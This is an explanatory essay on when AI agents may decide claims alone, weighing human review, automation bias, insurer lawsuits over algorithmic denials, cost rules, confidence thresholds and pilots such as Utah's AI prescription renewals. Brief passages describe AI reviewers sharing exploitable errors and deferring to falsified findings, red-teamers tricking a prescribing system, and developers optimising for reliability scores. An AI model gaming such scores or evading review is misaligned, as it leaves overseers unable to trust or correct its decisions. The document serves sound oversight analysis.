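Companies give each case to whichever employee is available. They expect identical cases to get similar treatment, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues note in *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield et al., 2016). The researchers tested this expectation at an insurance company with a "noise audit", in which several employees independently valued the same cases.

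strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the results. When two underwriters priced the same policy, the median difference was 55%. When two claims adjusters valued the same claim, it was 43%. The percentage is the gap between the two amounts divided by their average, so one adjuster might value a flooded kitchen at €7,850 and another at €12,150. The researchers also asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, and the median answer was 10%. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman put the figure for claims at 58%, but either number is several times what the executives expected.

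The airline's clerks mostly decide whether to pay, not how much, so these percentages don't carry over directly. But if two clerks disagree about whether a claim is valid, one of them must be wrong. If pairs of clerks disagree about 20% of thunderstorm claims, they get at least 10% of those claims wrong on average, and more if they sometimes make the same mistake. The airline could measure the disagreement rate by giving the same 200 storm files to two clerks. Until it does, it has little basis for assuming that its staff get only 3% of these claims wrong.

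### When a second judgement helps

If several people value something and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of their average shrinks with the square root of their number. Kahneman's example was Google, which at least halved the random error by having at least four people assess each job candidate independently. He said that averaging the prices set by twelve underwriters would remove most of the noise, but any bias they shared would remain.

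The same is true of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose clerks decide all 100,000 claims without seeing the agent's answers, and they get 3% wrong while the agent gets 1% wrong. If the clerks' errors are unrelated to the agent's, both are wrong on only about 30 claims. They disagree on about 3,900, which a senior colleague can examine. But if both rely on the same misleading manual, they will agree on far more wrong decisions, which will go through without that check.

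In practice, a reviewer usually sees the agent's answer first, which makes shared errors more likely.

### People who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. A clerk might accept an AI agent's wrong refusal, or miss a problem because the agent didn't flag it.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did best, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion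 was wrong. The experiment didn't include ratings made without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An airline would discourage its clerks from correcting wrong refusals if it made them write a paragraph to overturn a refusal but let them confirm one with a click.

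Other results are less discouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants identified an aeroplane, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The measured rate of automation bias, meaning a switch to the AI's wrong answer, was below 10% in both groups. Answering before they saw the recommendation may have helped, but the task was too different from reading mammograms for a direct comparison.

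*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The radiologists studied are a clear exception, so expertise offers some protection but not enough to rely on.

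In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people and AI systems working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining the two tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI system, and to hurt when the AI system was better.

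These experiments predate agents like the airline's, but the likely explanation applies to newer systems too. A reviewer has to know when to overrule the agent, and a person who is worse at the task will often be worse at judging when to step in. So if the agent gets 9% of thunderstorm claims wrong and the clerks get 3% wrong, having clerks review those claims is promising. On simple delays, where the agent gets 0.1% wrong and the clerks 3%, review may well make the decisions worse.

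### Whether review makes a bad system look acceptable

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks rules that require human oversight can be worse than useless. He examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot notice a system's errors and overrule it, as the policies expect them to. The policies therefore give false reassurance, he argues, which governments can use to justify systems they could not defend on their merits.

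The reviewer can also end up with the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the airline had a clerk sign 400 refusals a day, it could later blame the clerk for a wrong refusal that the managers had made almost inevitable by setting that pace.

Green would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, rather than let the system run without oversight. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

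Critics can reply that much of the evidence for Green's first step comes from experiments on people with no reason to care. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) offers a more constructive response. It accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes designing institutions around that assumption, for example by having several people decide together and requiring them to justify their decisions. Laux's position is closer to Green's than it first appears, since both want someone to check the overseers.

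Green's second step is harder to answer, because organisations do point to their reviewers when someone challenges a system. But people can also enforce a promise of human review, and two American lawsuits depend on such promises.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported on a process called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna. According to the insurer's internal documents, its doctors refused 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a month. A former company doctor said, "We literally click and submit". The 300,000 refusals took 100 hours in total, whereas spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours.

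One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain whose physician suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying in a letter that the test was not "medically necessary". According to the reporters, the medical director who signed the letter would not have opened his file.

InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory". Cigna said the lawsuits that followed were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works. In its formal answer to the plaintiffs, Cigna (2025) even denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

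Six patients sued Cigna in California. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, because doctors used the PxDx algorithm. The judge rejected this reading of the insurance plan in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). Letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain words. The judge also thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not oversee the algorithm.

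The judge assumed that the patients' account was true, as courts do at this stage, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors worked this way. But Cigna gave evidence that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six patients. Those three offered nothing to contradict it and lost their legal claims about the use of PxDx. The other three can still argue that Cigna breached its duties to them and broke California's unfair competition law. All six lost their legal claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't shown which terms of their plans covered the treatments.

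*Joint Stipulation* (2025) shows that the parties were still negotiating over documents that September, and Cigna was still fighting the case a year later. No court has decided whether Cigna's refusals were wrong.

If the patients' account is right, the doctors' speed was only part of the problem. If Cigna's preset criteria were enough to decide whether it owed the money, a doctor's signature added nothing, and the company could have told patients that software had made the decision. But if the answer depended on a patient's symptoms, as it apparently did for van Terheyden, a doctor had to open the file to get it right.

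### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth is about doctors who allegedly had too little freedom. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Wendell Potter, a prominent critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

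A tool called nH Predict compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to estimate how much care that patient will need. The families allege that UnitedHealth used this estimate in place of its doctors' judgement and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from it. Potter also cites reporting on internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days.

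UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool refuses anyone care. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. They send doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who review each patient's clinical information. The court had earlier noted that the company denied *any* use of nH Predict, but this filing says coordinators use it as a "care support tool". The court may have paraphrased a narrower denial. The important question now is how much the tool influenced the coordinators and doctors.

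Officially, this is the same approve-only arrangement that seemed promising for the airline. If the families are right, it fails when the people with authority to refuse are pressured to agree with a prediction.

Posts about the case often cite a 90% error rate for the tool. That figure is the families' estimate of the share of *challenged* refusals that the insurer or an appeal body reversed, and they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which provide almost no information about the other 9,980. According to Potter's figures for all private Medicare plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. So a high reversal rate is common in this market and doesn't by itself show that nH Predict caused the errors.

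In a 2025 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let part of the case proceed. Federal law blocked five of the seven claims. The remaining two rest on the insurance contract, which said that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. The judge also excused the families from completing a four-stage appeal. The families alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, and paid the few who reached the last stages so that no case got to court. The judge assumed these allegations were true.

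In March 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents that may provide the most informative evidence. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, they cover the performance evaluations and pay of coordinators and doctors, which could show whether disagreeing with the prediction harmed anyone's career. The article also mentions a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company behind the tool.

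The magistrate judge gave the families until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and said the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may slip, because on September 1 she postponed one deadline and asked the parties to propose extensions to the others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

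### Reviewing every claim or only some

A clerk might need five minutes to check a file the agent has prepared, instead of the ten it takes to decide a claim from scratch. Checking all 100,000 claims would then take about 8,300 hours a year, or five full-time jobs, and cost €250,000 at €30 an hour.

Suppose the clerks catch half of the agent's errors, a slightly higher share than the very experienced radiologists caught, and overturn 1% of its correct decisions. As before, 900 of the agent's 1,000 errors are in the 10,000 thunderstorm claims.

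| | No review | Review every claim | Review thunderstorm claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | €0 | €250,000 | €25,000 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 500 | 450 |
| New errors by clerks | 0 | 990 | 91 |
| Errors left | 1,000 | 1,490 | 641 |

Reviewing every claim makes the results worse, because the clerks see 99 correct decisions for each wrong one and so have far more chances to overturn a correct decision than to fix a wrong one. To break even, they would have to overturn fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions. For thunderstorm claims, they could overturn one in 20 and still break even.

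The table weights every error equally. If clerks review only refusals, any errors they introduce are overpayments, and the airline might reasonably accept two overpayments to prevent one wrongful refusal.

Selective review requires the airline to know where the errors are. If a programmer had set the delay threshold for compensation at four hours instead of three, the clerks studying thunderstorms would not be looking for that mistake. The airline could also review a random 5% of the other 90,000 claims for another €11,250. If the mistake affected 10,000 passengers a year, the sample would include about 500 of them, or two every working day.

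### A second AI system as the reviewer

Another AI system could check all 100,000 claims for much less than €250,000 and wouldn't get tired. The problem, again, is that it may share the first system's errors. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) discusses this problem in the review of scientific papers. Human reviewers are very inconsistent. In experiments at a large AI conference, other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But human reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out, while similar models often make the same mistakes. Someone who finds a trick that fools a model can also reuse it wherever that model is used, whereas a trick that fools one human reviewer may not work on the next.

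AI reviewers can also defer to what they are told. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents* gave an imaging agent false findings and found that its response depended on who had supposedly made them. The airline should therefore give the second system the flight and weather records but not the first system's answer.

A second system is most useful for choosing which claims a person should see. If each system gets 1,000 claims wrong and they share half of those errors, they disagree on 1,000 claims, and the agent is wrong on half of them. Clerks could check these in 83 hours for €2,500, a far better use of their time than reading 100,000 files. But they wouldn't see the 500 shared errors, so the airline would still need its random sample. A second AI system also wouldn't satisfy a law or usage policy that requires a person.

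### What reviewers need

The most basic requirement is that clerks have enough time, which the airline can check from its own logs. If they confirm refusals in ten seconds when the weather records alone take two minutes to read, they aren't reviewing them. More time won't help, though, if clerks see only the agent's summary. A summary that mentions the storm but leaves out the flights that took off during it will mislead a careful clerk as easily as a hurried one. The investigators who worked with MiDAS had the same problem because they started from wages the system had already averaged.

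Clerks should check the records and write down their own decision before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that deciding first reduces people's over-reliance on AI. Explanations are less dependable. They can make people trust a wrong answer more, and they help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A link to the airport's departure log therefore helps a clerk more than a long, persuasive account of the storm.

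Clerks also need to be able to overrule the agent without being penalized. A formal right to disagree does little good if managers set a target for agreement, as managers at UnitedHealth allegedly did. The airline could instead assess clerks on whether a later audit upholds their decisions, and tell them the results. If clerks hear only about the refusals that passengers appeal, they won't learn about the passengers who gave up.

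Planting test cases is the most direct way to find out whether review works. The airline could slip 200 files with refusals known to be wrong into the clerks' queue each month and intercept the results before they reach anyone. If the clerks catch 90, their catch rate is 45%, give or take seven percentage points. Planted files with correct refusals would show how often clerks overturn good decisions. The tests may also keep clerks alert. At twelve claims an hour and an error rate of 1%, a clerk meets a real error about once a day and can easily stop looking for errors after a few weeks of agreeing with the agent.

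## Criteria for letting an AI system decide alone

Human review costs money and can introduce errors, so the airline has to choose which decisions to review. For most claims, it can compare the cost of a review with the cost of the errors the review would prevent. But it should first set aside the decisions that need a person regardless of how those costs compare.

### Conditions that accuracy cannot override

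A legal duty to have a person decide is the simplest example. If Article 22 covers the airline's refusals and none of its exceptions applies, the agent may not refuse claims alone even if it never makes a mistake. An AI company's usage policy is a weaker constraint because a deployer can ask for an exception or switch to another model.

Other decisions should stay with a person because a single mistake could do too much harm. In a comparison of expected costs, 10,000 losses of €250 count the same as one loss of €2.5 million. That may be reasonable for a company's own money, but someone who loses a home gains nothing from the savings on other people's cases.

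To find such decisions, a deployer can use a question suggested in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis et al., 2022), from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation: what is the worst harm that one person could conceivably suffer from a single interaction with the system, even if it is extremely unlikely? An airline's agent that only decides delay compensation could wrongly deny a family €2,400. If the same agent also answered messages from stranded passengers, a passenger who had run out of insulin could die. The airline should then send those messages to staff, however well the agent handles compensation.

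### The cost test

For the remaining decisions, the airline can use a version of Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow developed for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can guess a smudged letter or reject it. Chow showed that it should guess only if the probability of a wrong guess, multiplied by the loss from an error, is less than the loss from a rejection.

The airline's clerks also make mistakes, so the rule needs one more term. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, q the probability that the decision is still wrong after review, C the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. If the agent decides alone, errors cost p × C per claim on average. With review, the cost is r + q × C. The airline should therefore automate when:

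(p − q) × C < r

Suppose the agent gets 2% of claims wrong, review reduces this to 1%, and each review costs €6. For a €300 claim, review prevents an average loss of €3, so it isn't worthwhile. For a €20,000 claim, it prevents an average loss of €200, so a person should review the claim. Review breaks even at €600, which is also the most that EU law gives a passenger for a delay. If review adds more errors than it removes, the reduction in the error rate, p − q, is negative, and the test favours automation even if review is free.

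The result depends heavily on what the airline includes in C. If it counted only its own money, wrongly refusing a €300 claim would have a cost of about minus €300, and every refusal would pass the test for automation, however bad the agent was. So C has to include the passenger's loss. If the managers also think that a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as an overpayment of the same size, C is €900 and refusals need review. The factor of three is the managers' judgement and can't be derived from the formula.

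C, the average cost of an error, also has to include rare disasters. If one error in 1,000 leads to a €500,000 dispute, C rises from €300 to about €800. Reviewing ordinary claims then becomes worthwhile, unless staff can identify the risky letters in advance.

### Confidence scores that find the errors

If the airline knows only that the agent's average error rate is 2%, it has to treat all €300 claims the same way. It could do better if the agent's confidence showed which claims were riskier. Suppose that out of 1,000 claims, the agent is unsure about 200 and gets 8% of them wrong, and is confident about the other 800 and gets 0.5% of them wrong. As before, reviewing a claim costs €6, and review removes half of the errors.

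| Claims reviewed | Cost of review | Errors left | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 20 | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| All 1,000 | €6,000 | 10 | €3,000 | €9,000 |
| The 200 unsure ones | €1,200 | 12 | €3,600 | €4,800 |
| 200 at random | €1,200 | 18 | €5,400 | €6,600 |

Reviewing the 200 claims the agent is unsure about is the cheapest option only if the agent's confidence is related to its errors. Otherwise, those claims are no more likely to be wrong than a random 200, and the airline would save money by reviewing nothing. The airline should test whether the confidence scores separate its agent's right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' scores generally did this better than earlier models' on the simulated airline tasks, but not noticeably better on the general-assistant tasks.

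In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough. Researchers measure its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. The airline could run the agent on 2,000 old claims with known correct answers, rank them by the agent's confidence, and choose the lowest confidence threshold above which errors are rare enough, with a margin for chance.

Letting a model decide only the cases it is sure about can work even when its own confidence ratings are poor. In *Trust or Escalate* (2025), Jung, Brahman and Choi used language models to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. To measure how sure a model was, they had it imitate several different human judges and checked how often these agreed. If they disagreed too much, a stronger model took over, and if that model was also unsure, the method gave no verdict. On comparisons where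 GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed at least 80% agreement on those it judged, and it judged almost 80% of them. An airline would need a much stricter target, so the system would decide fewer cases alone.

Conformal methods, a related family, give a statistical guarantee without assuming anything about how the model works. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Mohri and Hashimoto removed the least certain statements from a model's answer until what remained was correct with a chosen probability. The shortened answers were correct 80% to 90% of the time and kept most of the original text.

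For a compensation claim, a conformal method would produce "pay", "refuse" or both, and guarantee that the result includes the right answer in, say, 99% of cases. The agent could then decide alone whenever the result was a single answer. But the 99% applies to all claims taken together. A result that includes both answers can't be wrong, so all the errors are among the claims with a single answer. If 80% of claims get a single answer, up to 1.25% of those answers could be wrong. If only 10% do, up to 10% could be wrong.

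The guarantee also holds only on average, and only if new claims resemble the old ones. The agent could meet a 1% error target overall and still get 9% of thunderstorm claims wrong. The airline can set a separate threshold for thunderstorm claims if it has enough old ones with known answers.

Models may be worst at noticing when they lack the information to decide. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no good answer, for instance because a crucial detail was missing. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer. Newer models may do better, but an airline should not assume that its agent will stop when the departure log is missing, and ordinary code can check whether the log is there.

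### How many clean cases are enough

The cost test needs a value for p, and the airline can only estimate it. Suppose auditors check n randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this happening by luck is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3/n

After 300 cases without an error, the highest error rate still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is 1%. After 3,000, it is 0.1%. To show a rate below one in 10,000, an airline needs about 30,000 error-free cases, or about 47,000 cases if one of them is an error.

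Most airline claims don't need such a low rate. If review costs €6 and removes half of the errors, automating a €300 claim makes sense as long as the agent gets fewer than 4% wrong. Checking 75 claims and finding no errors would show this, but an agent with a 2% error rate would usually make at least one mistake in 75 claims. An audit of 500 claims that found ten errors would also be enough, because it rules out rates above about 3.4%.

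For a €20,000 claim, the error rate has to be below 0.06%, and showing this takes 5,000 cases without an error. For a €200,000 claim, it takes 50,000. An airline may not receive that many €200,000 claims in a century, so it cannot prove by counting errors that its agent is good enough to decide them. Expensive decisions usually have this problem, because they need more evidence and occur less often.

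The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent. If 30,000 claims come from 600 flights, the auditors have tested the agent's ability to identify the cause of a delay only 600 times, so it could still be wrong about up to 0.5% of flights. And a random sample of 30,000 claims may include only 3,000 about thunderstorms, so the error rate on those could still be as high as 0.1%.

### How updates and new cases undo the proof

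Suppose the airline has checked 30,000 claims and then switches to a newer model. The new model is probably better, but the airline hasn't checked any of its decisions yet. A new instruction or a redesigned flight database can also make the earlier checks unreliable as evidence about the current system. The airline can run the new system on the old claims, which takes little work because it already knows the answers. But if its engineers have been using those claims to improve the agent's instructions, the agent may do well on them and worse on new ones. The airline should therefore set aside some claims for testing that the engineers never see.

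The rules and the claims can also change while the system stays the same. When most of the EU reform starts to apply in October 2027, an agent that used to decide correctly on a delay of exactly three hours will get it wrong. A volcanic eruption could bring thousands of claims unlike any in the test. Caetano and colleagues advise caution about using AI wherever conditions change quickly or suddenly, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests over time, because performance can decline without anyone noticing.

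A small regular audit catches only large declines in accuracy. If the error rate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, an audit of 500 claims would have a 39% chance of finding an error. It would almost certainly find errors if the rate rose to 2%. That is good enough for €300 claims, since automating them remains worthwhile up to an error rate of 4%.

### Canada's four levels

Since 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has sorted the federal government's automated decisions into four levels by how serious, reversible and lasting their effects are. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any effects are usually brief and reversible. Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often irreversible.

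A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Outside experts must also review systems at Level II and above, and Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the distinction between Levels II and III. It added that people should check the quality of lower-level systems and be able to override them, and that departments should record overrides and complaints.

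A department finds its level by completing the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. A risk score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

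That deduction can determine whether a person has to decide. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. With good safeguards the score falls to about 45%, which is Level II, and the system may decide alone. This is defensible if the safeguards work, but the deduction depends largely on what safeguards the department says it has.

If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the tool requires it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it makes the system look safer. It would be better to require the highest score for risk questions. Departments may already underestimate risk, since Caetano and colleagues observe that organisations have incentives to do so when they have discretion.

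The directive is still a better model for the airline than a list of sectors, because its levels depend on how a decision affects people and whether anyone can undo it. It also requires a new assessment when a system's function or scope changes. But the scoring sets no maximum error rate, so two Level II systems could decide alone even if one made a hundred times as many mistakes as the other. The directive also doesn't let a Level III or IV system grant a benefit alone while leaving refusals to people.

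### What the Gradient and Princeton researchers add

Caetano and colleagues consider three questions critical before an organisation uses AI at all. Can the organisation measure how well the system achieves its goal? Has it defined clear limits on what the system may do? Can it detect unintended side effects?

The airline can answer yes to the first two questions, because the law defines a correct payment and ordinary code can enforce the limits. The third is harder, because many wrongly refused passengers never complain. Without a random audit of refusals, the airline should answer no and keep a person in charge.

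Some of the 2022 guidance is outdated because it predates agents built on language models. For example, it assumes that a machine cannot adapt to an individual customer. The three questions are still useful, because a more flexible system can go wrong unnoticed in more ways.

Rabanser and colleagues propose requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy. They suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial phase, as aviation regulators do before an aircraft system enters service, and investigate incidents afterwards.

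Rabanser and colleagues don't specify minimum scores. They cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would be far too strict for meal vouchers. The cost test can set a minimum for ordinary losses, but it needs the error rate for each type of claim as well as a general reliability score. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that organisations could use good scores to justify deploying a system too early.

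### An AI system that diagnoses eye disease

At least one medical AI system decides alone under strict conditions. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore. It checks images of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, and no doctor has to interpret them.

The task is very narrow. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes of an adult with diabetes who has never been diagnosed with retinopathy. If the system finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, it recommends another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor to assess, it gives no result, and the staff can retake them or refer the patient.

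Before the authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of expert graders who had better images. They had decided in advance that the system had to detect at least 85% of the people with the disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%, and it could give a result for 96.1% of patients.

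The system therefore missed about one in eight people who had the disease. Retinopathy can cause blindness, but it usually develops slowly, and the patient should be tested again within a year. The alternative to the AI test is also often no examination at all. In a trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024) with 164 young people who had diabetes, everyone offered the AI test at their clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. In the cost test, q has to include the patients who never see the reviewer, because even a specialist who makes no mistakes would miss most of the disease if they saw only 22% of patients.

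Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance, as the American Medical Association has argued developers of autonomous medical AI should. The clinic is still responsible for using the camera properly and acting on the result. An airline, by contrast, would still be liable to its passengers no matter what its supplier agreed to cover.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

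Utah is testing a riskier decision. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The pilot started in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene.

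The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and the company also excluded injections. Before each renewal, it must check for side effects, allergies and interactions with other drugs. It must refer complicated cases and conflicting information to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time.

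Renewing a prescription gives the patient what she asked for, but a wrong renewal is less safe than a wrong payment. If her kidneys have deteriorated, another 90 days of the same drug could injure her. Refusing can also harm her if she runs out of medicine, so the cautious choice is to pass the case to a physician.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of the state's AI prescription renewal pilot. In Phase One, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase Two, a physician reviews every renewal soon after the system issues it. In Phase Three, physicians check only a random sample. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in Phase Two. A 10% sample would miss about nine in ten of the dangerous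 renewals, whereas a physician reviewing every renewal might still reach the patient before she takes many pills.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report every month how many requests its system accepted and denied and how often physicians agreed. Doctronic must also tell the state about complaints and harmful outcomes. The agreement runs for 12 months, and either the state office or the company can end it at any time. Injured patients keep all their legal remedies against Doctronic, which must also cover claims against the two state agencies involved. The state promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI. These protections make Doctronic the obvious party to sue and avoid turning the physician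 into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### What the Utah results show so far

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would approve about 655 of them, and neither physician would approve about 22.

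The 97% figure is probably too high. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed with the system, which could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also checked the 655 accepted renewals, they would probably have questioned some. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged the renewals by the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not have noticed. The state has started an independent review.

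When the system did not recommend renewal, physicians agreed 69% of the time and thought it was too cautious in the other 31%. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more. Approving more might help patients, but it would also weaken the evidence, because the 91% doesn't cover the borderline cases that a less cautious system would start to approve.

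After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements it had analysed as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. An outside team that tried to trick the system had found possible vulnerabilities, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of incidents is weak evidence that the AI is safe while physicians still approve every renewal.

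Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, calls the safeguards meaningful and says that physicians will review the output for the first 250 patients. By the rule of three, even if none of the 250 renewals were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2%. The review would also cover only about one patient per drug, so it could easily miss a mistake that affected a single drug.

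The company's earlier evidence is also indirect. In its application, it cited a study of 500 urgent-care appointments in which its AI's treatment plan matched the physician's in 99.2% of cases. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a drug someone has taken for years is still safe.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This objection is not decisive, because it applies to any system that gains autonomy gradually, and would have applied to the retinal system if its developer had introduced it that way. But it is a good reason to require more than 250 cases before Phase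 Two.

Doctronic was still in Phase One after seven months, which suggests that Utah is not rushing. But the state is widening the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI now have pilots too, and that two large health systems have signed on.

### Introducing the airline's agent in stages

The airline could first have the agent decide every claim without putting its decisions into effect. Clerks would decide the same claims without seeing the agent's answers, and a senior colleague would examine the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Two months of this would cover nearly 17,000 claims, at little extra cost because the clerks would have decided them anyway.

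The agent could then start paying claims up to a cap, while clerks still made every refusal. The cap would be €600 under the numbers in the cost test. Before each stage begins, the airline should write down the error rate at which the agent would move to the next stage and the rate at which it would return to the previous one. Otherwise, managers who have already cut the number of clerks will be tempted to accept whatever rate they find.

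Passengers also need a way to correct mistakes, though an appeal helps only those who make one. In Britain, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains that human intervention after an automated decision must involve a review that could change the outcome.

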